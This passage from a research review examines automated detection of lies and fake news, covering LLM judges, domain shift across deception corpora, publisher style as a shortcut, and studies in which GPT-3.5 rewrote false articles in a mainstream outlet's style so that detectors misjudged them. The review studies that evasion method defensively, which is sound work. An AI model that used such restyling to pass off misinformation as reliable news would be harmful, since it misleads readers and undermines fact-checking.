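In their explanations, the models also applied the same rule to very different kinds of text. Llama cited vagueness for 14 court statements and called all of them deceptive, correctly in 11 cases. It also cited vagueness for 16 descriptions of other people and called all of them deceptive, but 11 were honest. One honest speaker had said that a group stopped seeing someone "just because the, that whole reason", which is vague but normal in speech. The models often took strong emotion as a sign of honesty, yet in the descriptions of others they frequently called sincere admiration deceptive.

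### Giving a model theories of deception

Models may also need better advice about what to look for. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* tested this with retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches a set of documents for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. The researchers collected 50 academic works on seven theories of deception and split them into 5,808 passages. They chose most of the works with help from the theories' developers or closely associated scholars. For each statement, the program retrieved the six passages from one theory's collection that best matched the statement in wording and meaning.

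Four models then judged 700 statements from hotel reviews, descriptions of friends, court transcripts and two sets of interviews with students who denied cheating at a trivia game. GPT-4o and Llama 3 date from 2024, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash from 2026. Each model judged every statement under each of the seven theories, with and without retrieved passages, for a total of 39,200 judgements.

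Retrieval made no difference to accuracy, which was 54.5% with the passages and 54.6% without them. Overall, the models classified 58.3% of statements as truthful. If half the statements were lies, the models correctly classified about 63% of truths and 46% of lies. Bond and DePaulo's averages for people are very similar.

The choice of theory affected the models' bias much more than their accuracy. Average accuracy ranged from 50.9% to 58.8%, and the best result came from an approach based on looking for details and complications, which are unexpected events that make a story more complex. But the share of statements called truthful ranged from 32.2% under the verifiability approach, in which the judge looks for checkable details, to 88.1% under truth-default theory, the view that most communication is honest. The models apparently used each theory as a default assumption when a text gave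 little evidence either way.

The experiment doesn't show what models would do without any theory, because the comparison prompts also described each theory's principles and left out only the passages. Some theories were also at a disadvantage because they deal with facial expressions or behaviour that a transcript doesn't record. On one set of cheating interviews, accuracy ranged from about 30% to 73% depending on the theory. A score of 30% means the theory's signs of lying were more common among honest students than among liars.

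Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most accurate of the four models and the most likely to call statements truthful. Neither it nor DeepSeek V4 Flash was its developer's most capable model, so more capable ones could do better. But greater knowledge would help only with lies that contradict facts the model has learned. Bias depends on the material as well as the model. According to the same paper, earlier work found that GPT-3.5 (2022), GPT-4 (2023) and Bard (2023) labeled nearly everything truthful, even when instructed to be suspicious. Gemini 1.5 Flash (2024) tended to label descriptions of friends truthful but statements in videos of the cheating interviews deceptive.

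### Did the task hide the cues?

The DeFaBel results could mean that lying leaves almost no trace in text, or only that this task removed the traces. Participants had little to lose, and they had no reason to feel guilty because the researchers had asked them to argue against their beliefs. They also didn't have to invent an experience. Someone who argues that camels store water doesn't need a false memory with sights, sounds and places, so Reality Monitoring gives little reason to expect honest and deceptive texts to differ. The verifiability approach gives little reason either, because neither the honest nor the deceptive writer is describing events that a witness or a camera could confirm.

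Velutharambath and colleagues suggest that persuasive writing may also hide cues to deception, because liars and debaters use the same techniques. They accept that emotionally charged or high-stakes lies may be different. The public forum and the bonus in the second version were meant to raise the stakes, but the stakes were still far lower than those a suspect faces in a police interview.

Low stakes can't be the whole explanation, though, because the opinion essays were also low-stakes arguments and models detected lies in them fairly well. One difference is that people care more about abortion than about camels. Another is that the opinion essays didn't have to persuade anyone. People giving their real view had more to say, and in DecOp they used "I" and words such as "think" more often. In DeFaBel, everyone had 100 to 150 words to persuade a stranger about a matter of fact, with the chance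 of a bonus. Honest and dishonest writers therefore had similar reasons to make an effort and little reason to mention themselves.

Whether this removed a real sign of lying or an artifact depends on how people lie outside the laboratory. A fraudster trying to sell something has a strong reason to be persuasive, so he may write more like the DeFaBel writers than like a student producing a half-hearted essay, but someone caught off guard by a question may not.

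Another possible explanation is that some participants used text generators. The four older corpora date from 2014 to 2021, before ChatGPT, while the DeFaBel participants wrote between 2023 and 2025. The researchers prohibited such tools and challenged people who seemed to have used them, but acknowledge that they may have missed some. If a chatbot wrote both of a participant's arguments, the two would probably differ less than if the participant had written them. An experiment could separate these explanations by having people write under supervision about both abortion and camels, and offering a bonus for persuasion in only half the cases.

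## What happens when the domain changes

Most of the accuracy figures so far come from detectors trained on one part of a dataset and tested on another. In use, a detector would have to classify statements about other subjects, from other people who lie for other reasons. Researchers call this domain shift, and it often reduces accuracy to chance.

### Two ways to fail

Sometimes the new texts look different but the cue still points the same way. In other cases the cue itself changes direction. Statement length shows both problems in the three datasets that Loconte, Russo and colleagues used to train FLAN-T5:

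| | Average honest text | Average deceptive text | Effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memories of real or invented events | 270 words | 241 words | 0.32 |
| Opinions on disputed topics | 67 words | 51 words | 0.52 |
| Plans | 47 words | 54 words | −0.22 |

Suppose a detector learns from the memories that longer texts are more likely to be honest, and puts its cut-off at 255 words, halfway between the average lengths of honest and deceptive memories. Almost every opinion is shorter than that, so the detector would call nearly all of them deceptive and be right half the time. Length is an even better cue for opinions than for memories. In the formula *w* · *x* + *b*, only the constant *b* is wrong. Moving the cut-off to 59 words, the average length of an opinion, would raise accuracy to about 60%, and calculating that average doesn't require knowing which opinions are deceptive.

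Changing the cut-off can't fix this detector on the plans, where liars wrote more than honest people, because the weight *w* has the wrong sign. A cue with an effect size of 0.4 gives an accuracy of Φ(0.2), or 58%, in the training domain. If the cue reverses in the new domain, accuracy falls to Φ(−0.2), or 42%, which is worse than chance. AUC helps distinguish the two problems because it stays at 0.61 if only *b* is wrong but falls to 0.39 if the cue reverses.

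Real detectors combine many cues, and some may reverse while others don't. Ten independent cues with an effect size of 0.26 each give 66% accuracy. If three of them reverse, accuracy drops to 57%, and if five reverse, they cancel out the other five and accuracy drops to 50%. Accuracy would also be 50% if all ten cues disappeared, so a score at chance doesn't show whether cues reversed or disappeared.

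### Opinions, memories and plans

Loconte, Russo and colleagues fine-tuned two sizes of FLAN-T5 on 2,500 opinions, 5,506 memories and 1,640 plans. They trained the model on each dataset separately, on two datasets while testing on the third, and on all three together. The table shows the larger model's accuracy.

| Training data | Tested on opinions | Tested on memories | Tested on plans |
|---|---|---|---|
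| The same dataset | 82.6% | 80.6% | 71.5% |
| The other two datasets | 49.4% | 54.2% | 55.7% |
| All three datasets | 82.7% | 79.9% | 72.3% |

With this many texts, the results of 54% and 56% on unseen datasets are slightly better than guessing, but not by enough to be useful. The researchers describe them as chance level. A larger model didn't help on unseen datasets. It beat the smaller one by about four points on memories when both had trained on memories, but was a point worse when neither had.

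The researchers also measured 26 cues in each dataset. Several of them changed direction:

| More common in | Opinions | Memories | Plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete words | Lies | Honest texts | Honest texts |
| Details of place and time | Lies | Honest texts | Honest texts |
| Words about thinking | Honest texts | Lies | Lies |
| References to oneself | Honest texts | Lies | Lies |

Concreteness was the strongest sign of honesty in the plans but of lying in the opinions. This may be because people who hold a view on abortion weigh abstract arguments for and against it, while people faking a view make simpler, more concrete claims. Someone who remembers a concert, by contrast, can give concrete details such as where they sat and when the sun set.

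A model trained on memories and plans would therefore learn at least four cues that signal the opposite in opinions, and accuracy on unseen data was lowest for opinions. All four cues work the same way in memories and plans, but the researchers never trained a model on one and tested it on the other without also including opinions. The experiment may understate how well a detector transfers between similar kinds of statement.

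Accuracy recovered when the training data included all three datasets, but the model could have learned a separate rule for each dataset instead of a general one. It was trained on most of the texts from each, and it could easily distinguish an opinion about euthanasia from a plan to go swimming.

### Fourteen corpora

*UNIDECOR* (Velutharambath and Klinger, 2023) is a much broader comparison that puts 14 English corpora into a single format. The 164,085 texts include reviews, opinion essays, court testimony, humorous radio stories and chat messages from Diplomacy, a strategy game in which players often betray their allies. The average text has 9 tokens in one corpus and 4,691 in another.

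None of the word categories or readability measures tested was a consistent sign of lying. In eight corpora, "I" was more common in deceptive texts, contrary to the idea that liars distance themselves from what they write. But it correlated with honesty in essays about abortion, the death penalty and friends (*r* = 0.13) and in a set of book reviews (*r* = 0.39).

The researchers then fine-tuned RoBERTa on each corpus and tested it on all the others. It usually did best on the corpus it had trained on, and transfer was better between corpora with similar vocabulary. A model trained on the hotel review corpus that Ott and colleagues began had an F1 score of 0.76 on a second review corpus, which covers hotels and electronics. A model trained on the second corpus scored 0.66 on the first.

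These scores look respectable until one compares them with a detector that calls everything deceptive. If a share *b* of the texts are lies, that detector has a precision of *b* and a recall of 1, so its F1 score is

2*b* / (1 + *b*).

Half the hotel reviews are fake, so calling every review deceptive would score 0.67, slightly above the model's 0.66. The paper describes the other dataset as about 70% deceptive, but one of its tables reverses the two counts. If the description is right, calling everything deceptive would score 0.82, compared with the model's 0.76.

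Accuracy can be just as misleading. RoBERTa reached 95% accuracy on the Diplomacy messages with an F1 score of 0, because 95% of the messages are honest and it found none of the lies. The share of lies also varies between domains, from 5% in that corpus to 80% in another.

### Can distance predict failure?

If some domains are closer together than others, it might be possible to predict where a detector will work. To test this, Panda and Levitan (2023), in *Deception Detection Within and Across Domains*, fine-tuned BERT on each of five datasets and tested it on all five:

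| Trained on | News articles | Single sentences | Opinion essays | Hotel reviews | Politicians' statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | **79%** | 52% | 50% | 57% | 62% |
| Single sentences | 47% | **64%** | 40% | 48% | 58% |
| Opinion essays | 57% | 50% | **61%** | 46% | 50% |
| Hotel reviews | 52% | 50% | 55% | **91%** | 45% |
| Politicians' statements | 50% | 50% | 50% | 51% | **67%** |

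Average accuracy was 72.5% within a domain and 51.0% across domains. Even the best cross-domain result, 62% on politicians' statements, is below the 65% that a detector would get by calling them all deceptive. The labels for these statements also come from fact-checkers, so they show whether a statement is accurate rather than whether the speaker meant to deceive.

Most of the results across domains are too close to 50% to show whether cues reversed or disappeared. DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, gave a clearer result. After training on the opinion essays, it classified only 35.9% of 320 hotel reviews correctly. Half of those reviews were fake, so chance would almost never produce such a low score, and reversing every verdict would have given 64%. The word "I" may be part of the reason, since it was associated with honesty in essays from the same collection but with fakery in the hotel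 reviews. BERT scored 46% on the same test, so the size of the reversal depends on which cues a model learns.

Panda and Levitan tried five ways to measure the distance between two domains, then checked whether accuracy fell as distance grew. A correlation of −1 would mean that distance predicts accuracy perfectly.

| What the measure compares | Distance | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|
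| Vocabulary | 1 − (words in both domains / words in either) | −0.25 |
| Frequencies of common words | 1 − e^(−*D*) | −0.36 |
| Word weights in two trained detectors | Average difference between a word's two weights | −0.27 |
| Average text embeddings | (1 − cosine similarity) / 2 | −0.09 to −0.52 |
| Similarities between word embeddings | 1 − e^(−average *D*) | 0.10 |

*D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ *P*(*i*) ln(*P*(*i*)/*Q*(*i*)), which is zero when distributions *P* and *Q* are identical and grows as they become more different. Two domains with 10,000 words each and 6,000 in common have a vocabulary distance of 1 − 6,000/14,000, or 0.57.

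The researchers tested embeddings from four models, which makes eight measures in all. Only one correlation was statistically significant, the −0.52 for DistilBERT without fine-tuning, and it accounts for 27% of the variation in accuracy. Eight independent tests would produce at least one such result by luck about a third of the time. Nearly all the accuracies were also close to chance, so there was little variation to predict.

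A more basic limit is that most of these measures compare texts without using the labels. Two sets of opinion essays could have the same vocabulary even though "I" is a sign of honesty in one and of lying in the other. Comparing the word weights of two detectors could reveal this, but it requires labelled texts from the new domain, which could be used to test the old detector directly.

Distance could still help in choosing which existing dataset to train on. Panda and Levitan report an average accuracy of 55.0% when choosing by distance and 51.1% when choosing at random, but their figures match those obtained by choosing a test set for each detector, rather than a training set for each kind of text. Even a perfect choice of training set would have averaged only 56.5%.

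### Training on several domains at once

Pooling datasets lowered accuracy for BERT but not for the larger FLAN-T5. When Panda and Levitan trained a single BERT model on all five datasets, its average accuracy was 63.2%, compared with 72.5% for separate models. Accuracy fell from 91% to 72% on the hotel reviews and from 61% to 49% on the opinion essays.

The researchers suggest that conflicting cues from different domains confused the model. But FLAN-T5 also had to learn from datasets with conflicting cues, so the mix of texts may matter more. Politicians' statements and single sentences made up 87% of the five-domain training data and opinion essays less than 2%, while the smallest dataset in the FLAN-T5 experiment, the plans, made up 17% of the total. The researchers also stopped the five-domain training once accuracy stopped improving on a validation set with roughly the same mix, so the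 essays had almost no influence on when training ended.

Plots of BERT's embeddings support the idea that a pooled model learns a separate rule for each domain. After BERT was trained on all five datasets, each domain's texts split into an honest cluster and a deceptive one. If the model had found something that deceptive texts have in common, one would expect those from different domains to cluster together, but they didn't.

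Labelled texts from the new domain help much more than texts from other domains. When a detector was trained on one other dataset, adding a third of the new domain's training texts raised average accuracy from 51% to 65%. Adding all of them raised it to 70%, but models trained on the new domain alone reached 72.5%, so including the other domain's texts slightly lowered accuracy at that point.

### New people, same task

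Accuracy can fall even when the task stays the same and only the people change. In *Automated verbal credibility assessment of intentions*, a support vector machine used LIWC categories to classify statements about weekend plans with 80.65% accuracy. The researchers then ran the same classifier on 385 statements from new participants, and it classified 61.3% correctly. Accuracy was 63.1% on the 187 statements whose writers, like everyone in the first experiment, had first read a long, detailed example.

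The new sample may not explain most of this drop. The classifier scored 80.65% by getting 25 of 31 statements right, and with so few statements the 95% confidence interval runs from 63% to 93%. That score was also the best of four, and the highest of several noisy scores tends to be partly luck.

The instructions had also changed. In the first experiment, liars received an extra detail, such as a holiday "to Spain with a friend", while honest participants saw only "a holiday". Liars named more people and places, perhaps because the researchers had supplied some. When everyone received the same kind of instruction, the effect size fell from about 0.54 to 0.22 for people and from 0.42 to 0.24 for places. Liars still named more of both, contrary to what the verifiability approach predicts. They may have felt safe doing so because nobody could check a plan that hadn't happened yet.

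A classifier trained on part of the second sample scored 67.1% on the rest. The classifier from the first sample scored about six points lower on the second, and some of the difference could come from its smaller training set.

### Languages and cultures

Pronouns are also an unreliable cue across cultures. *Evaluating LLMs on Deceptive Text Across Cultures* (Papantoniou, Papadakos and Plexousakis, 2025) summarises earlier findings that liars from individualist cultures use fewer first-person pronouns and more third-person ones. Liars from collectivist cultures may show no difference or do the opposite, perhaps to distance their group, rather than themselves, from the lie. In one earlier study, liars from individualist cultures also gave fewer perceptual details and more social ones, while liars from collectivist cultures did the reverse.

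Complexity may carry over better between domains. Papantoniou and colleagues found that honest writers used longer sentences in the human-written texts of several datasets. But for most datasets they list a cue only if it also appeared in a language model's paraphrases of the same texts, so their results could be missing exceptions.

They also tested whether detectors trained in English work in other languages. They fine-tuned six open models of 4 to 14 billion parameters on ten English corpora and tested them on texts in Dutch, Italian, Romanian and Spanish, with separate Spanish sets from Spain and Mexico. The fine-tuned models generally did better than prompted models in these languages too, so some of what they learned in English carried over. The advantage was large for Dutch and smaller for the others.

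Genre could explain this difference as well as language or culture could. The Dutch texts are product reviews, and the English training data contains thousands of reviews, while the texts in the other languages are essays about friends or disputed topics. The difference therefore doesn't necessarily mean that people who lie in Dutch write more like people who lie in English. The researchers acknowledge that using country to represent culture is crude.

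Models specialised in Italian, Spanish or Romanian did worse than general ones, and the Romanian model scored 50.2% when given no examples. Specialising a model in a language evidently doesn't teach it how speakers of that language lie. When asked to write honest and deceptive texts as a native speaker from each country, Gemma 2 (2024) used much the same signs of deception for every country, such as positive emotion and the present tense.

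### One person as a domain

If cues differ between groups, they may also differ between individuals. A detector built for one person could use that person's habits, but it needs many labelled statements from them. For *A Personal Model of Trumpery*, Van Der Zee, Poppe and colleagues (2021) used Donald Trump's tweets, which *The Washington Post* had fact-checked.

They trained a logistic regression on 469 tweets from February to April 2018, 30% of which the newspaper had judged incorrect. Incorrect tweets averaged 40 words, against 31 for correct ones, and contained more than twice the share of negations such as "not" (*d* = 0.69). They also mentioned other accounts less often and had fewer religious words. On 484 tweets from the preceding three months, the model had an AUC of 0.79 and an accuracy of 74%. It caught 68% of the incorrect tweets and wrongly flagged 25% of the correct ones. Calling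 every tweet correct would have given 77% accuracy, so the AUC is better evidence than the accuracy that the model learned something.

The researchers compared this model with 24 sets of word categories from earlier deception research. The best set scored 69%, five points lower. But the researchers had refitted a model for each set to Trump's tweets, so these models were partly personalised too. The comparison measures the benefit of choosing word categories to suit one person, but not how well a detector trained on other people would judge that person.

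Part of the advantage may come from subject matter rather than personal style. Removing either topical categories, such as religion and money, or length lowered accuracy by four to five points. A tweet that offers prayers is unlikely to contain a factual error, and a longer tweet has more room for one. Both patterns could separate correct tweets from incorrect ones even if every error were an honest mistake.

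Van Der Zee and colleagues argue that random mistakes wouldn't change a person's language, and conclude that Trump's incorrect tweets were not random mistakes. They may be right, but honest mistakes need not be random. Someone could be wrong about trade more often than about other topics, and words about trade would then predict errors. The labels don't show which of the false claims Trump believed.

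### Why the average loss looks small

These results seem to conflict with the meta-analysis by Loconte and colleagues, in which testing on a different dataset cost only 4.7 points on average. But "a different dataset" covers very different changes, from new participants doing the same task to a new kind of lie:

| What changed | Accuracy without the change | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier tweets by the same person | 73% | 74% |
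| New participants, same task (plans) | 67% | 61% |
| Hotel reviews from other cities | about 88% | 74% |
| Paid fake reviews, then Yelp reviews | 89% | 53–55% |
| Opinions, memories and plans | 72–83% | 49–56% |
| Five unrelated datasets | 72.5% | 51% |

An average over such a range is a poor guide to any single case. A gap of 4.7 points could arise if every detector lost about that much, or if roughly one in seven fell to chance level and the rest lost nothing.

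The average also compares different studies rather than the same detectors before and after a change. Only 30 of the reports tested on a different dataset, and those may have used easier datasets. Lopsided test sets can also hide failures, as with the 95% accuracy on Diplomacy messages. The meta-analysis adjusts for the size of the larger class, but only through a single average trend, which can't identify a detector that always gives the same answer.

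Anyone who wants to use a detector on a new kind of statement therefore has to test it on labelled examples of that kind. With 100 statements, half of them lies, the measured accuracy could be off by about 10 points in either direction, so a test this small can barely distinguish a detector that is 60% accurate from random guessing. With 400 statements, the margin is about 5 points.

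## Writing style as a sign of false news

In news, the most important change of domain is often a change of publisher, because each publisher has its own style. News labels indicate whether an article is accurate, not whether its writer was honest. A detector that has only the text can classify an article by matching its claims to known falsehoods or by its style.

### Why false news often sounds different

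*Fake News in Sheep's Clothing* (Wu, Guo and Hooi, 2024) describes reputable outlets as valuing accuracy and a balanced tone, while unreliable ones often use sensational language, cite weak sources and take sides. Emotional, one-sided stories tend to spread well on social media, which gives outlets that depend on clicks a reason to write them.

Some researchers also cite the Undeutsch hypothesis, which, like Reality Monitoring, holds that accounts of lived experience differ from accounts of imagined events. The hypothesis fits news poorly because reporters mostly write about things that happened to other people, so even a true article usually isn't a memory of its author's experience.

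An outlet's tone probably comes from its audience, politics and editing, which affect everything it publishes. A partisan website can cover a real scandal as angrily as an invented one, so tone should distinguish outlets from each other better than it distinguishes true from false articles within an outlet.

### Partisan style and false claims

Potthast, Kiesel and colleagues (2018), in *A Stylometric Inquiry into Hyperpartisan and Fake News*, tested this with 1,627 articles that nine American publishers posted on seven weekdays in September 2016. Three publishers were mainstream (ABC News, CNN and Politico), three were hyperpartisan, or extremely one-sided, on the left, and three were hyperpartisan on the right. Journalists at BuzzFeed checked each article's facts. Leaving out 64 articles without factual claims, they found:

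| Publishers | Mostly true | Mixture of true and false | Mostly false | Share with serious errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 806 | 8 | 0 | 1% |
| Left-wing | 182 | 51 | 15 | 27% |
| Right-wing | 276 | 153 | 72 | 45% |

The researchers counted both mostly false articles and those mixing true and false content as fake news. They trained random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, on features of style, including function words, parts of speech, short sequences of letters, readability scores and the share of quoted words. In the tests on these nine publishers, the training and test articles always came from different publishers.

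| Task | F1 using style | F1 from putting everything in the target class |
|---|---|---|
| Finding hyperpartisan articles | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Finding satire | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| Finding false articles among hyperpartisan ones | 0.46 | 0.56 |

Style identified partisanship fairly well but was no use for finding false articles, where it was 55% accurate and calling every article true would have been 61% accurate. The satire result comes from a separate collection with an ordinary split between training and test articles, so traces of particular publishers may have contributed to it.

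The failure on false articles shows up only because the researchers left mainstream articles out of that test. With them included, a rule that flags everything from a hyperpartisan publisher would catch 291 of the 299 false articles and classify 70% of all articles correctly, but it would be wrong about 458 of the 749 articles it flagged. Those errors would not show up in a dataset that takes its true articles from mainstream outlets and its false ones from partisan sites, because it contains no accurate partisan articles.

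Potthast and colleagues suggest using style to decide which articles fact-checkers should read first. Their detector recognised 89% of hyperpartisan articles and 62% of mainstream ones. If it flags true and false articles from the same kind of publisher equally often, it would flag about 976 of the 1,563 articles, including 262 of the false ones. Fact-checkers could then skip 38% of the articles, a modest reduction in work, but would miss 12% of the false ones.

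The left-wing and right-wing publishers also wrote alike. When trained on only right-wing and mainstream articles, the detector grouped 74% of left-wing articles with the right-wing ones. In the opposite test, it grouped 66% of right-wing articles with the left-wing ones. The researchers confirmed the similarity with unmasking, which repeatedly removes the features that best separate two groups of texts. If accuracy collapses quickly, only a few superficial features separated the groups. Accuracy fell fastest when they compared left-wing with right-wing articles.

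The corpus covers one week of an American election campaign. A modern transformer might find subtler signs of error than these features could, but it is also better at recognising publishers.

### When detectors learn the publisher

Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues (2021) found in *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets* that models can do well by memorising which website goes with which label. When no website appeared in both the training and test data, accuracy dropped by more than 10% for every model they tested.

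*What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) examines a widely used corpus with the same problem. It treats each article as a pair,

*d* = (*s*, *c*),

where *c* is the content that makes the article true or false and *s* is everything that reflects the publisher, such as formatting, editing and house style. The corpus takes its real and fake articles from different publishers, so *s* predicts the label even if a detector learns nothing from *c*. Deleting source tags, metadata and duplicate articles doesn't solve the problem, because the remaining signal is spread across the text instead of sitting in a few words. This is the trouble with ISOT's Reuters articles too. A researcher can delete the word "Reuters", but not the way Reuters reporters write.

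### Giving each article the other side's style

If detectors depend on style, changing a text's style should fool them. Language models now make this easy, though Potthast and colleagues argued in a 2017 draft of their paper that style is as hard to manipulate as it is to represent in a computer. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems*, a 2026 survey by Wei, Hu and colleagues, classes this kind of rewriting as "content camouflage".

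Wu and colleagues built the best-known test. They asked GPT-3.5 to rewrite each test article "using the style of" a named publisher, and they kept the article's original label. GPT-3.5 rewrote false articles in the style of CNN or *The New York Times*, and real articles in the style of a tabloid, either the *National Enquirer* or *The Sun*.

The articles came from three balanced datasets. PolitiFact has 450 articles about politics, GossipCop has 7,916 about celebrities, and Labeled Unreliable News (LUN) has 7,500, with satire, hoaxes and propaganda making up the unreliable half. The researchers tested 13 detectors: four neural networks designed to detect false news, six fine-tuned language models and three prompted models. They also built a detector called SheepDog, which trains on restyled articles.

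The table shows six of the 13, before and after the rewrite that used CNN and the *National Enquirer*. The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for real and false articles.

| Detector | PolitiFact | GossipCop | LUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE (convolutional network, text only) | 0.80 → 0.71 | 0.71 → 0.68 | 0.79 → 0.66 |
| DualEmo (BERT with emotion features) | 0.88 → 0.72 | 0.75 → 0.69 | 0.82 → 0.57 |
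| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.87 → 0.76 | 0.74 → 0.71 | 0.82 → 0.52 |
| KPT, fine-tuned | 0.88 → 0.74 | 0.74 → 0.72 | 0.84 → 0.52 |
| GPT-3.5 (2022), prompted | 0.70 → 0.42 | 0.56 → 0.40 | 0.80 → 0.60 |
| Llama 2 13B (2023), prompted | 0.63 → 0.33 | 0.54 → 0.26 | 0.71 → 0.33 |

The largest drop was for Llama 2 on LUN, where macro-F1 fell by 38 percentage points to 0.33, less than half its original score. A detector that gave every article the same label would also score 0.33. Llama 2 scored even lower on GossipCop, so it must have reversed some of its predictions there.

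Fine-tuned models lost the most on LUN and very little on GossipCop. Wu and colleagues suggest that satire, hoaxes and propaganda have such distinctive styles that detectors trained on LUN rely heavily on style. They also say that LUN's training and test articles come from different publishers, though elsewhere the paper describes a random split, which would normally put articles from the same publisher in both sets.

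The paper presents the attack mainly as a way to disguise false news, but half of the rewritten articles are real ones. Results for all four combinations of publishers make it possible to look at the two halves separately. These are RoBERTa's scores on LUN:

| | False articles in the style of CNN | False articles in the style of *The New York Times* |
|---|---|---|
| Real articles in the style of the *National Enquirer* | 0.52 | 0.54 |
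| Real articles in the style of *The Sun* | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Changing which tabloid the real articles imitated made a difference of 0.16, while changing the style used to disguise the false ones made almost no difference. Much of the drop in performance on LUN therefore comes from real news that sounds like the *National Enquirer*. Propagandists have little reason to write such articles, but the problem matters for honest tabloids. The rewriting may also have made some labels wrong, since a model told to imitate a sensational tabloid could exaggerate an accurate story until it is inaccurate.

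### Wrong, but still confident

A wrong verdict does less harm if the model gives it low confidence, because a person can then check the article. Singh, Goyal and Sharma (2026), in *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*, tested whether models' confidence falls when a change of style makes them less accurate.

They tested Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, without fine-tuning, on the same three datasets and rewritten articles. Each model was given an article and chose between answers A and B, one meaning "real" and the other "fake". The letter that meant "real" varied between articles, so that a bias towards answer A could not distort the results.

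A model is well calibrated if the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far it is from this:

ECE = Σ (|*Bₘ*| / *n*) × |acc(*Bₘ*) − conf(*Bₘ*)|.

*n* is the number of verdicts, and *Bₘ* is the group of verdicts whose confidence falls in the *m*th of ten equal ranges. The formula multiplies the gap between each group's accuracy and average confidence by the group's share of all verdicts, then adds the results. Suppose a model gives 80 verdicts with an average confidence of 95%, of which 72 (90%) are right, and 20 with an average confidence of 65%, of which 11 (55%) are right. Its ECE is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10, or 0.06. If its confidence stayed the same but only half the verdicts in each group were right, its ECE would rise to 0.39.

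The table first shows accuracy on the original articles and under the most damaging of the four publisher combinations. It then shows expected calibration error (ECE) on the original articles and averaged over all four combinations.

| Model and dataset | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, strongest attack | ECE, original | ECE, average attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, PolitiFact | 74% | 33% | 0.12 | 0.39 |
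| Llama 3, LUN | 87% | 37% | 0.02 | 0.34 |
| Llama 3, GossipCop | 60% | 33% | 0.17 | 0.45 |
| Qwen 2.5, PolitiFact | 77% | 32% | 0.18 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 2.5, LUN | 89% | 41% | 0.07 | 0.40 |
| Qwen 2.5, GossipCop | 62% | 31% | 0.29 | 0.56 |
| Mistral, PolitiFact | 74% | 37% | 0.08 | 0.33 |
| Mistral, LUN | 77% | 40% | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Mistral, GossipCop | 59% | 36% | 0.18 | 0.40 |

Accuracy under the strongest attack was significantly below chance in all nine cases, even on PolitiFact, whose test set has only 90 articles. The models' confidence hardly changed. The published figures imply that Llama's average confidence on LUN was about 87% for the original articles and no more than about 82% under attack, while its average accuracy fell from 87% to 49%.

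Singh and colleagues also traced how the verdicts formed inside the models. They used the logit lens, which applies a model's final output step to an earlier layer:

*p*ₗ = softmax(*W* · LN(*h*ₗ)).

In this formula, *h*ₗ is the model's internal representation after layer *l*, LN is the normalisation the model applies before its output, and *W* turns the result into a score for each token. The outcome, *p*ₗ, shows what the model would answer if it stopped at that layer. On original articles, an answer emerged about two-thirds of the way through the layers. The model then briefly became overconfident, and the last layers brought its confidence closer to its accuracy. On rewritten articles, the last layers largely failed to make this correction, as accuracy stayed at or below chance in the upper layers while confidence remained high.

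The attack gives real news a tabloid tone and false news a respectable one, so models that rely on tone would tend to misjudge both, which could explain accuracy below 50%. Accuracies of 31% to 41% suggest that tone strongly influenced the verdicts. The paper doesn't report the two kinds of error separately, so it is unclear whether the models mostly accepted disguised false articles or rejected real ones.

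Llama's accuracy on LUN was about 37% when real articles imitated the *National Enquirer* and about 59% when they imitated *The Sun*. The false articles made up half the test set and had the same disguises in both cases, so the share of real articles that Llama classified correctly must have differed by about 44 percentage points. Llama therefore labelled at least 44% of the real articles in the *National Enquirer* style as false. It must also have labelled at least 26% of the disguised false articles as real, or its accuracy in the *National Enquirer* case would have been above 37%.

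A second experiment rewrote true and false articles in the same tone. Objective and neutral rewrites changed ECE by between −0.03 and +0.10. Sensational and emotional rewrites raised it by 0.22 to 0.40 and cut accuracy to between 58% and 83% of its original level. This again suggests that the models tend to reject true stories told in an alarming way. The results don't prove that the models can recognise a false story told calmly. A neutral tone could make them accept more false articles and more true ones, with little change in overall accuracy.

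GPT-3.5 wrote all the rewritten articles, and its sensational prose may be unusually uniform. Some detectors are also biased toward labeling any machine-written news as false. The experiment has no control task, such as naming an article's topic, that is unrelated to truth. If sensational rewriting also made the models worse at such a task, the problem would be unfamiliar text rather than the way they judge truth. Singh and colleagues call this test the most important experiment still to do. The three models have only 7 or 8 billion parameters and date from 2023 and 2024, so the results may not apply to larger or newer ones.

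### Sentiment, style, topic and perplexity

Tone is one of several shortcuts open to a false-news detector. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truth over Tricks*, studied four:

- sentiment, or whether a text sounds positive or negative;
- style, meaning how subjective or neutral it is;
- topic;
- perplexity, which measures how surprising a language model finds the words.

Each of these properties can be associated with false news in a particular dataset, but none makes a claim false. To test whether detectors used them, the researchers chose training texts in which a property was associated with one label and test texts in which it was associated with the other. For example, false posts might be mostly negative in training and mostly positive in the test. As a control, they used the same number of training texts, chosen at random.

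Reversing sentiment in this way lowered the accuracy of DeBERTa, a model related to BERT, from 90% to 31% on Pheme, a collection of Twitter rumours. Accuracy stayed at 100% on one news collection, perhaps because a pattern even stronger than sentiment separated the labels, and it rose in a few other cases.

The researchers then had Llama 3 8B add such properties to the texts, again pairing them with one label in training and with the other in the test. The table shows average accuracy over 16 datasets.

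| Detector | Original texts | Positive or negative sentiment | Formal or informal tone | Simple or complex words | Young or old author |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained | 78% | 9% | 9% | 7% | 73% |
| DeBERTa, trained | 80% | 19% | 7% | 6% | 75% |
| Mistral 7B, prompted | 54% | 52% | 54% | 54% | 55% |
| Llama 3, prompted | 59% | 53% | 56% | 57% | 54% |

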